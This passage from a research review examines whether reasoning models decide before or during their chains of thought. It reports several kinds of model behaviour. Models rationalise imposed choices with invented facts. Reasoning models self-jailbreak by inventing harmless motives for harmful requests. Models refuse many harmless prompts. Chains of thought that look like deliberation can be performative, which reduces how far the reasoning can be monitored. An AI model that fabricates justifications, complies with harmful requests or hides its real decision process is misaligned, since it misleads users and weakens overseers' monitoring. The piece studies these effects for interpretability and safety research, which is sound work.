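Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call and it made the call anyway, its average chain grew from 208 to 477 tokens. When they pushed it towards a tool call and it still didn't make one, the length hardly changed. Steering seems to have worked best on decisions that the model already reasoned about at some length. In all eight comparisons, the decisions that flipped had longer chains before steering, on average, than those that held, in one case 420 tokens against 158.

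Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original. In the clearest example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When steered, it reasoned that the user might want the song and that the available tool was the volume control, so it should set the volume to 100.

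This sort of justification was very common when steering produced a tool call. In 156 of the 161 such flips that the two judges classified the same way, the model invented a fact or dismissed a constraint. When steering prevented a tool call, only 4 of 88 flips had this sort of justification, and the models mostly hedged at length, wavered between the two actions, or argued smoothly for the new choice. For example, one model had been about to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but under steering its reasoning noted that the user hadn't named the state, and it asked for more information instead.

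The difference may come from the task. A needless tool call almost always requires an invented detail or a tool that doesn't fit, while a model can excuse a missing call as caution. In both directions, though, the model often gave reasons for a choice the researchers had imposed, and a reader of the chain of thought could not tell that the choice was imposed.

### Forecasts that reasoning barely changes

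A choice between two actions is relatively easy to predict. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended questions about future events, where the answer might be any name or phrase. Their prompts included news articles, and the model was Eternis-Forecaster 32B, from a family trained for forecasting.

To find out what the model would answer before reasoning, the researchers added an empty thinking section after the prompt, followed by the tag that opens the answer. This forced the model to answer immediately. Because the added text comes after the prompt, it leaves the pre-reasoning state unchanged, whereas an instruction to skip the reasoning would change it.

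The researchers drew ten forced and ten reasoned responses per question. The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other question sets taken from Al Jazeera. The answers are open-ended, so accidental matches are much rarer than on yes-or-no questions, where guessing can reach 50% and a 67% match rate would be unremarkable.

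Reasoned answers also disagree with each other. In a related test on the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the share of reasoned responses that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as sampling became more random. A forced answer appears to match the usual reasoned answer about as well as one reasoned answer matches another, though this comparison is rough because the models and measures differ.

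Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. It changed the usual answer on about a third of the questions, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or consisted of corrections offset by new errors. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The model's stated confidence hardly depended on reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions.

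The articles in the prompt help to explain this. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only about 30% of the time when they didn't. A model can find a name in its prompt in a single pass. If the name isn't there and the model doesn't know it, more reasoning won't produce it.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. Their evidence shows that the model could usually have given the same answer immediately but, as in the factorial example, the model might reach that answer again through its reasoning.

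They also tested whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the forecast. They removed one article at a time from the 8B model's prompt, and 460 of these removals moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. This suggests that some articles influenced the forecast in ways the reasoning didn't show. But the measure counts shared words and characters, so it could miss a change in how the model weighs the same facts. Each probability was also an average of just three responses, so some of the shifts may be due to chance.

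When the researchers inserted a fabricated article instead, the model was far more likely to cite the evidence it used. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without citing it on 2.5%.

### Decisions that appear only at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that one kind of decision could barely be read before the model began reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and asked whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. Speaking is right when, for example, the group has accepted a factual error or needs a term defined. In the full dataset, speaking is right at only about 13% of the decision points.

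Like the tool-call study, Mendi and Bent's study used a reasoning model and a choice between two actions, but it had stricter controls. They compared examples within the same type of intervention, so the probe couldn't succeed just by telling types of conversation apart. They also trained a classifier on the words of the prompt alone, to measure how well the text predicted the choice.

Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 and the text classifier's was 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error for a test on 196 examples. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

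The jump at the end is less informative than the flat stretch before it. By the last token, the model may already have written that it should stay silent, and the probe may only be detecting those words. But if the model had decided at the start and used the chain of thought to justify that decision, the probe should have detected some sign of it in the first three quarters of the chain.

The pre-reasoning state did contain information about the situation. A second probe identified which of five types of intervention the conversation called for with 51% accuracy, compared with 29% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The probe's accuracy fell to 34% by the end of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent infer that the model recognises the kind of situation as it reads and uses the reasoning to turn that recognition into a decision.

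Behavioural tests also show that the reasoning affected Qwen3-8B's decisions. When the model had to answer without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler moved it back towards speaking at those moments. Keeping the first half of its real reasoning brought its decisions closer to those it made with the full chain, so the content had a modest but statistically reliable effect beyond the presence of text.

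The negative result comes only from three-line contexts that the researchers reconstructed from the original scenarios. In complete conversations, the state before reasoning did contain a modest signal about the decision beyond what the text provided, although the decision was still much easier to read after the reasoning.

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern in controlled arithmetic problems. The models in the study computed the answer while writing the chain of thought, not when they first read the problem.

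A model may compute something early and still not rely on it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a counting task in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers could read the count at every depth they sampled. Editing the last token of the prompt changed the answer little, while shifting the count at the position of every item changed it in three of the six models. When the researchers transplanted activations that carried a different count and left reasoning turned on, the model went back over the items in its chain of thought and undid the transplant's effect in 38 of 39 cases.

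### Why some answers are settled early

The pre-reasoning state can contain an answer only if the model's layers have already computed it from the prompt. Detecting an anachronism takes little computation, since the model only has to retrieve roughly when two things existed and check whether those periods overlap. Long arithmetic can require more sequential steps than the model can perform in one forward pass.

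On the sports questions in the study by Cox and colleagues, accuracy without reasoning and the probe's AUROC rose together across the three Qwen 2.5 models. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy was 66%, 70% and 80%, and AUROC was 0.81, 0.90 and 0.96. The two Gemma models followed this pattern less closely. On logic, the larger one was only three percentage points more accurate without reasoning than the smaller one, but its probe was far better.

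What a model can do in one pass also depends on its training. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to output its decision to speak or stay silent without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt then predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. The fine-tuned model also made better decisions than the original did with reasoning, scoring 0.620 against 0.536 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent. So the network was large enough to make the decision in one pass, but its original training hadn't taught it to. When the fine-tuned model had to reason, its score fell to 0.367.

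Training may partly explain why tool calls are so easy to read from a model's internal state before it reasons. Developers train models to choose between calling a tool and replying, just as they train them to refuse harmful requests, and a model may need little deliberation for a choice it has practised many times. It has probably had less practice with questions that users rarely ask, such as whether to interrupt a meeting.

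The number of possible answers also matters. When every question has a yes-or-no answer, a single direction such as "implausible" can indicate the answer to all of them, and even a vague leaning gives a good prediction. The answer to an arithmetic problem might be any number, so the probe has to recover that particular number. But having only two options doesn't guarantee that the answer can be read early, since the choice to speak or stay silent was the least readable of all.

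Two of the studies tested the same reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and got different results. Cox and colleagues found weak early signals on three of their four question sets, while Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the model's tool calls well before it began to reason. Its training was the same in both studies, so the difference probably comes from the task, and reasoning models don't always make their decisions in the chain of thought. The failure to steer GPT-OSS is also weaker evidence than it seems, because steering may require a different technique in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments for this reason.

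If early answers depend on what a model can do in one pass, they should become more common as models improve. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability.

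A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together. It also discusses looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers more than once and so fit more steps into a single pass. According to a press report cited in the post, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although they call their measures imperfect proxies. A model that can answer without writing can have an answer before its reasoning begins, but it may still work the problem out again in its reasoning, as the counting models did. People also give better models harder problems, so a model that can solve older problems early, in one pass instead of a page of reasoning, may still need to write out its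 reasoning for the new ones.

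## Whether refusing a request is settled before the reasoning

Models are trained heavily on when to refuse harmful requests, as they are on when to call tools, so the decision to refuse may also come before the reasoning. But the intent behind many requests is unclear. A question about how a poison works might come from a novelist or a poisoner, and the model has to weigh being helpful against avoiding harm. If it does this weighing while it reasons, whether it refuses should depend on the reasoning.

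### Refusals that a probe can predict

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* on four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them worded to trick a model into complying, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which merely sound dangerous. A final response counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labelled it as one. The models often complied with harmful prompts or refused harmless ones. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 27%, but it also refused 45% of the main set of harmless prompts.

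A probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the final response would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than guessing, so the token's text doesn't explain the probe's accuracy.

This state comes one token after the pre-reasoning state. But Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt. These probes were weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. The signal therefore appears as the model finishes reading the request, much like the tool-call signal that Esakkiraja and colleagues found.

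The control accounts for the first token but not for the wording of the prompt. The harmless prompts came from five collections, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the prompts from one and 3% from another. A probe could therefore beat guessing just by recognising a collection's style.

### How much the rest of the reasoning changes

To estimate the odds of a refusal partway through, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final responses and calculated q, the share that were refusals. They measured how open the outcome still was by averaging

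4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin tosses would average 0.875. With only the first 20% of the chain in place, the average was already below 0.2, and it fell further as the prefix grew. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point.

The measure shows that responses from the same cut agree with each other, not that early cuts agree with late ones. If a model always refused when cut at 20% and always complied when cut at 60%, it would score 0 at both cuts. A more direct test compares the same models with and without reasoning. The majority decision, out of 32 responses in each mode, stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, reasoning tended to make three of the models more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. So reasoning didn't make the models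 consistently better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained to imitate its written reasoning, were much safer with the chain of thought switched off. Their decisions after reasoning therefore often differed from the ones they would have made immediately.

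### Wavering that leaves the outcome alone

A chain of thought about a doubtful request can look like deliberation. It may raise the possibility that the request is illegal, then suggest that the user may have a good reason, and then return to the first concern. To find out whether such switches matter, Ri and colleagues sampled four chains for each of 500 prompts. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains, depending on the model, switched leaning at least once.

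For each switch, Ri and colleagues cut the chain just before and just after it, and sampled 100 final responses from each cut. They called the outcome locked if at least 95 of the 100 responses from the earlier cut agreed. About 74% of switches happened when the outcome was already locked. Between 71% and 92% of switches produced no statistically significant change in the refusal rate, and they call these "performative". The rest nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

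A switch that doesn't change the decision can still be part of real deliberation. For example, a model may consider an innocent explanation for a clearly harmful request, reject it, and rightly keep to its decision to refuse. The labels are also uncertain, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of the sentences. Still, readers can't infer from a model's hesitation that the outcome was undecided.

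The share of switches that had a significant effect varied between models. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.20 switches per chain, of which 0.10 (8%) had a significant effect. GPT-OSS-20B averaged fewer switches, 0.32 per chain, but 0.09 of these (28%) had a significant effect.

### The same request, refused and answered

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied how much the outcome varies between rollouts. They gave 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts to four models and sampled five chains of thought per prompt and five final responses per chain. A language model scored each response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores, first over all the responses to a prompt and then over the responses that followed a single chain.

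| Model | All responses to a prompt | Responses after one fixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction would occur even if the chain had no influence, because five responses agree by chance more often than 25 do. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, five responses will all agree 59% of the time, but 25 responses only 7% of the time. That could explain much of the drop for Qwen3-8B, but not why variation nearly disappeared in GPT-OSS-20B. Every rollout of a prompt starts from the same state, so any variation that fixing the chain removes must have come from words the model sampled while reasoning.

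A complete chain usually contains the model's decision, so fixing all of it doesn't show when the outcome was settled. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore chose prompts whose outcome varied widely between chains but hardly at all between responses to the same chain. After each sentence of a chain, they had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the response ten times. In the distilled Llama model, the variation in outcome dropped sharply in the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole chain.

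Small differences in the first sentence could decide whether the model refused. On one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model nearly always complied after an opening in which it was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, with an average score of 0.98 over 15 rollouts. It refused all 15 times after an opening in which it noted that "someone is asking me" how to do it. In the published examples, all nine openings that described another person asking led to scores of 0.07 or less. The openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher.

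The written reasoning determined the outcome in these cases, but neither opening weighs any reasons. GPT-OSS-20B comes closer to deliberating, which is consistent with a larger share of its switches having an effect. OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought, whereas the distilled models learned by imitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this difference in training may explain the contrast, but the models also differ in size.

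### How the two results fit together

Suppose a user asks how to unlock a phone that belonged to a dead relative, and a model refuses in 70 of 100 rollouts. In 70 of the 100, the chain of thought begins by noting that the user wants to get past a security lock, and 67 of these end in refusal. In the other 30, it begins with what the family might need, and 3 end in refusal. The best forecast from the pre-reasoning state is "refuse" every time, which is right in 70 rollouts. After the first sentence, the best forecast is "refuse" for the first opening and "not refuse" for the second, which is right in 67 + 27 = 94. Ri and colleagues' measure of openness falls from 0.84 for the prompt alone to about 0.22 after the first sentence.

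The prompt sets the probability that the model will refuse, and the first sampled sentence resolves most of the remaining uncertainty. Ri and colleagues first cut the chain off after 20% of its length, when the model would normally have already written the opening sentence. The agreement they found at that point is what we would expect from Yamaguchi and colleagues' results, and it doesn't show that the prompt alone had fixed the outcome.

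A high AUROC doesn't show that either. For example, a test set might contain ten prompts like the phone example, 45 that the model always refuses, and 45 that it always answers. A probe that predicted each prompt's probability of refusal exactly would have an AUROC of 0.996 on one rollout per prompt, even though the outcome on ten of the prompts depended on sampling.

Prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers seem to be a minority. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got both responses across five random seeds at a temperature of 1, at which models draw tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

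Reasoning may influence the decision more in hard cases. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into Qwen3-4B's reasoning about harmful and hateful requests for music playlists. The effect on the model's internal safety signal soon faded in easy cases but lasted for several steps in hard ones. However, they defined hard cases as those in which a flawed step made the model's decisions worse, so some difference was to be expected.

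### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A probe that predicts refusals may be detecting that a request is harmful, not that the model has decided to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers put a medical model's internal state into words as it read a request. Safety concerns appeared for 11 of the 14 requests the model later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Refusal language appeared for only 5 of the 14 while the model was reading, but for all 14 once it was writing. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared and the model complied anyway.

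*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found a similar gap in reasoning models, which classified 95% to 99% of a set of harmful prompts as unsafe when asked directly, yet complied with 60% to 95% of them. In s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on a thousand science and puzzle problems, the activations at the last token of the prompt already leaned towards compliance. Its reasoning then often added an innocent motive that wasn't in the prompt. For a request about how to steal customers' card details from a shop, for example, the added motive was testing the shop's security. This looks like post-hoc reasoning, but the text may also have contributed to the compliance, because in one chain that Yong and Bach traced sentence by sentence, the excuses moved the activations further in that direction.

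Other researchers report that the refusal signal collapses at a particular point, but they disagree about where. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that in poorly aligned models, a probe's refusal score stayed high during the reasoning and fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the response. This seems to contradict an early decision to comply, but the probe may mostly detect a harmful subject, because they trained it on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered. The models could have represented the request as harmful throughout without ever being set to refuse it.

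In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead found that the refusal signal collapsed at the first generated token in three distilled models, relative to related models that don't reason. Two of the distilled models began the vast majority of their responses with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. A drop in the average signal is compatible with the accurate probes in Ri and colleagues' study, because a probe needs only a difference between prompts the model will refuse and prompts it will answer.

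### Activations against text

The mixed messages in a chain of thought also make it hard for a reader to predict the response. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) gave harmful prompts to s1.1 models and distilled DeepSeek models, and compared several ways of predicting whether the response after the reasoning would be safe. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the safe responses and labels few unsafe ones as safe. On s1.1-7B, a probe on the activations scored 69 to 74 out of 100 on three benchmarks, against 52 to 65 for the best text classifier on each. GPT-4.1 and a group of computer science graduate students did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases. The probe's lead was smaller on the distilled models, and on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, a text classifier did slightly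 better than the probe.

The probe could also predict the response before the reasoning had finished. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before the chain began to between 75 and 80 at its end, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction needs about half the chain. This is later than Ri and colleagues' results suggest, but the probe was trained on complete chains, and the same information may take a different form in earlier activations. Chan and colleagues tested only the probe on these early predictions, so they don't show how well a reader of the first few sentences would have done. Such a reader might do quite well with the distilled models, where the first sentence can decide the outcome.

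## When the first guess disagrees with the later reasoning

A model doesn't always keep the answer it has before it reasons. Asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, counted three, and then wrote, "But I thought strawberry has two Rs". It recounted, got three again, and kept questioning the result for several more rounds before answering correctly. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace this behaviour to a guess the model forms as it reads the question, which they call its internal bias. They argue that when this guess conflicts with what the reasoning finds, the model checks its work far more than it needs to.

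Researchers call such redundant reasoning overthinking. It takes extra time and computing power, and according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), overlong chains can also make answers worse. If Dang and colleagues are right, a first guess can shape a chain of thought even when it doesn't affect the final answer.

### Sampling the guess

To find out what a model would have guessed, Dang and colleagues fill in its thinking section with a sentence such as "I will answer directly", close the section, and add "The answer is:" for the model to complete. They use four wordings, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them, and sample 16 direct answers with each, for 64 per question. The inserted text leaves the pre-reasoning state unchanged, as in the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues.

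The model then answers the same question once with its normal reasoning. The deviation degree is the distance between the direct answers g₁ to gₙ and the reasoned answer a:

D = (|g₁ − a| + … + |gₙ − a|) ÷ n for numerical answers

D = the share of direct answers that differ from a, for multiple choice

The first of these is the mean absolute error. For numerical answers, n can be slightly below 64 because the researchers discard guesses that are orders of magnitude away from the most common one. The reasoned answer a is the model's conclusion, whether or not it is correct, so D measures how much the model's guesses differ from its own reasoned answer, not from the correct one.

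They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on three kinds of task. In CharCount, the model counts how often a letter occurs in a word, with the question in either Chinese or English. All 10,000 words contain the letter at least three times and have at least one doubled letter, which makes guessing harder because a model may process two adjacent letters as a single token. KnowLogic consists of logic puzzles with four options, and more than one can be correct. The third task was to solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

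The guesses were often wrong. On the Chinese version of CharCount, DeepSeek-R1's most common direct answer was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% after reasoning. On AIME 2024, its guess was right on one of 30 problems, and the other two models guessed none correctly.

How often reasoning overturns a first guess depends on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B to answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of it. Depending on the model, the forced answer never changed on 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, 87% to 99% of tool choices, and only 8% to 31% of numerical problems. These shares understate how often the first and last answers agreed, because an answer that changed for one sentence and then changed back counts as changed. Even so, a model's first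 guess at a number seldom stays the same throughout its reasoning, and most of Dang and colleagues' tasks require numerical answers.

### Longer reasoning after a distant guess

For each model and dataset, Dang and colleagues split the questions into a lower-deviation half and a higher-deviation half, and compared their average output length in tokens.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 (low / high deviation) | QwQ-32B (low / high deviation) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (low / high deviation) |
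|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount, Chinese | 557 / 736 | 716 / 866 | 944 / 1,229 |
| CharCount, English | 435 / 511 | 699 / 799 | 453 / 548 |
| KnowLogic | 2,966 / 4,214 | 5,695 / 7,167 | 5,714 / 6,928 |
| AIME 2024 | 7,935 / 9,764 | 10,240 / 13,522 | 8,882 / 12,710 |
| AIME 2025 | 9,991 / 12,610 | 10,814 / 14,934 | 11,846 / 15,012 |

The high-deviation half was longer in all fifteen comparisons. The difference was 21% to 43% on Chinese CharCount, KnowLogic and AIME 2024, the results the paper presents first, and 15% to 21% on English CharCount. Words such as "wait" and "but", which the researchers counted as a rough measure of reflection, also became more frequent as deviation rose.

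Each AIME comparison is weak evidence on its own. Each half contains only 15 problems, and lengths vary between problems with standard deviations of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the gap is more than twice its standard error in only one of the six comparisons. The CharCount halves each contain thousands of words, and the gaps between them are much too large to be due to chance.

Part of the CharCount gap comes from chains that never finish. Sometimes a model repeats the same passage until it reaches the token limit (4,096 here), which Dang and colleagues call parroting. On Chinese CharCount, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did this in 6.6% of high-deviation cases and 2.8% of low-deviation ones. If the averages include these cases and all of them ran to the limit, leaving them out would shrink the gap from 30% to about 20%. In that case, the typical chain would have grown by less than the average,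 even if the conflict causes parroting, as the researchers believe.

### Could difficulty explain it?

Hard questions produce both bad guesses and long reasoning, so deviation and length would rise together even if the guess had no influence. To control for this, Dang and colleagues measured how many tokens the model wrote before it first reached its answer. They reasoned that a harder question needs a longer first solution. In the two cases they examined most closely, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on Chinese CharCount and QwQ-32B on KnowLogic, this first part was about equally long at every level of deviation. Nearly all the extra length came after the model first reached its answer.

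That rules out the simplest version of the objection, that high-deviation questions just take more steps. It doesn't rule out difficulty altogether, since a question can take few steps and still be easy to get wrong. Counting the letters in a word with several doubled letters takes no more steps than in another word of the same length, but it is easier to make a mistake, so a careful solver would check the count.

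The deviation degree is also nearly a measure of difficulty. On a multiple-choice question that the model eventually answers correctly, D is the share of direct answers that were wrong, which is a reasonable definition of how hard the question is without reasoning. On AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, D may also depend on the size of the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1's guesses at one problem whose answer is 211 were between 15 and 25. If models generally guess small numbers, the high-deviation half will mostly contain problems with large answers, and these may take longer to solve or check for reasons unrelated to the guess.

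The method for finding the first answer is rough too. The researchers split each chain into chunks and took the earliest chunk containing the model's final answer, so if the model first concluded 2, reconsidered and then settled on 3, the reconsideration counts as part of the first solution. For some multiple-choice questions, they had to infer the answer's position from summarising phrases. The control also fails for DeepSeek-R1 on KnowLogic, which has one of the largest gaps in the table (42%). There, the questions with the lowest deviation also had a shorter first solution, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that those questions may have been simpler.

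A more convincing test keeps the questions the same and changes something about the guess. There were two experiments of this kind, both on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

### Taking the question away

In the first experiment, they let the model reason until it reached its answer, deleted the question from the prompt, and had the model continue from its own reasoning. If the question keeps reviving the first guess, the model should then stop sooner. They expressed the effect as a share of the reasoning that remained after the first answer:

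r = (original length − length with the question removed) ÷ (original length − position of the first answer)

On AIME 2024, for example, the model originally wrote 10,796 tokens and reached its answer after 5,023, so it wrote 5,773 more after the answer. Without the question it wrote 7,706 tokens, which is 3,090 fewer than before, so r = 3,090 ÷ 5,773, or 53.5%.

| Dataset | First answer at token | Length with question | Length without question | Cut in remaining reasoning |
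|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount, English | 259 | 541 | 453 | 31.1% |
| CharCount, Chinese | 245 | 1,082 | 783 | 35.8% |
| KnowLogic | 4,922 | 6,321 | 5,858 | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 34.3% |

Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on CharCount. It rose on the harder datasets, largely because some chains that had been stuck in repetition now finished. On AIME 2025 it rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, a difference of three problems.

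So most of the deleted reasoning was redundant, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the guess. A model that can no longer see the question can't check its answer against it, and might stop for that reason alone. The results for the two halves suggest that both the guess and the inability to check affect chain length. On Chinese CharCount, removing the question shortened the high-deviation chains by 32% and the low-deviation chains by 22%. The guesses in the low-deviation half were already closer to the reasoned answer, so conflict between the two can't easily explain a cut that large. The gap in length between the halves narrowed from 31.5% to 15.2% on Chinese CharCount and from 43.1% to 12.5% on AIME 2024. This narrowing is better evidence of the guess's influence than the overall cut is.

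How much a model checks its answer also depends on things unrelated to a first guess. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared models' reasoning on problems presented alone with their reasoning on problems presented with a long input or in a multi-turn conversation. With a long input, the reasoning before the first candidate answer was 12.4% shorter, and the reasoning after it was 36.1% shorter. In a multi-turn conversation, the reductions were 5.5% and 21.1%. A change of context can therefore reduce a model's checking by about as much as removing the question did on four of Dang and colleagues' five datasets.

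### Training in a different guess

In the second experiment, Dang and colleagues changed the model's first guess. They took the 500 Chinese CharCount questions with the lowest deviation and the 500 with the highest, leaving out any that had led to parroting. For each low-deviation question, they wrote 50 versions of a false statement about the word, like "There are 2 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", and fine-tuned the model on them. For the high-deviation questions, they used true statements. The statements contained no reasoning, so the training didn't directly teach the model to reason for longer or shorter. They then asked the model the same questions again.

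Any fine-tuning might change the length of a model's output, so for comparison, other copies of the model were trained on false or true statements about different words and tested on the same questions.

| Questions | Training statements | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low deviation | False, about other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Low deviation | False, about the tested words | 454.9 | 83.4% |
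| High deviation | True, about other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| High deviation | True, about the tested words | 412.1 | 76.6% |

Training a wrong count into the model made its reasoning 28% longer, and training in the right count made it 31% shorter. Both differences are more than four times their standard error, with 500 responses in each condition. Difficulty can't explain them, because the words and questions were identical within each pair. This is the best evidence in the paper that a stored wrong answer causes extra reasoning.

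The effect may come mostly from a minority of chains. The standard deviation of chain length rose from 147 tokens to 478 with the false statements, which is consistent with most chains hardly changing and some becoming very long.

It is less clear that the first guess lengthened the reasoning. A model that has learned the sentence "There are 2 letters 'r'" can recall it at any point, including halfway through a count, so the experiment shows that a false memory lengthens the reasoning but not when the memory has its effect. The experiment also covers only one model and one rather artificial task. It would be hard to train a model to hold a wrong guess about an AIME problem without also changing what it knows about the mathematics.

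### How the guess could return

Dang and colleagues hypothesize that the activations at the question's tokens encode the guess, and that the model retrieves it whenever it attends to the question while deciding whether to continue. To test the first part, they trained a small neural network to predict the most common direct answer, a number from 1 to 5, from the activations at layer 24 of 48, averaged over the question's tokens. After training on 2,000 questions, the network was right on 85% of 200 others.

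A high score here is unsurprising, since the model computes its direct answers from those same activations. The result does show that the guess is fairly easy to read by the middle of the network. But the model probably guesses higher for long words and words with many repeated letters, so a classifier given only the word might have done well too. The same objection applies to a similar probe, which still predicted the original guess 72% of the time at points just before the model wrote a word like "wait".

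For the second part, they measured how much attention the model paid to the question as it wrote each token. They scaled the scores so that 1 means a token in the question receives an even share of attention. In layers 21 to 30, attention to the question was low during most of the reasoning and rose to more than four times that level just before the model wrote a reflection word. The other layers they examined didn't show such a strong increase.

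Attention scores show where a model gets information from, but not which information it takes. A model that looked back to check which letter it was supposed to count would show the same increase as one retrieving an old guess. Dang and colleagues suggest that the model is probably checking its reasoning when it looks back, and that this revives the guess as a side effect. They also tried stopping the reasoning when attention to the question passed a threshold. On Chinese CharCount, this cut the gap between the two halves to 9.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.9%. As with deleting the question, the gap could have shrunk partly because the model did less checking overall.

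One of their results complicates this account. They took 100 questions on which the model first guessed 2 but then correctly reasoned its way to 3, and made it answer after each sentence of its reasoning. On average, the model switched to 3 after only one step, in which it spelled out the word, and the guess had no visible effect after that. The guess faded gradually only in a subset chosen for its strong bias. So the model would typically have answered correctly if interrupted after that first step, and whatever made it keep checking was too weak to change its answer.

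A model's first estimate can also conflict with what the model would prefer to be true. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that longer reasoning went with less biased estimates in most of the models tested. The paper suggests this is because a first estimate on the side the model disfavours leads to both more reasoning and less bias. That estimate appears within the chain of thought, so the conflict arises while the model is writing.

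Several existing methods for reducing overthinking, such as fine-tuning on shortened chains, steering, and stopping early when a probe judged the answer correct, made chains shorter without removing the effect of deviation. Dang and colleagues conclude that the influence of the guess persists, because the percentage gap between the halves was 31.5% before these methods were applied and 27% to 46% afterward. But the same gap in tokens is a larger percentage of a shorter chain. Measured in tokens, every method reduced the gap, from 294 to between 121 and 258.

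### Deviation and spread

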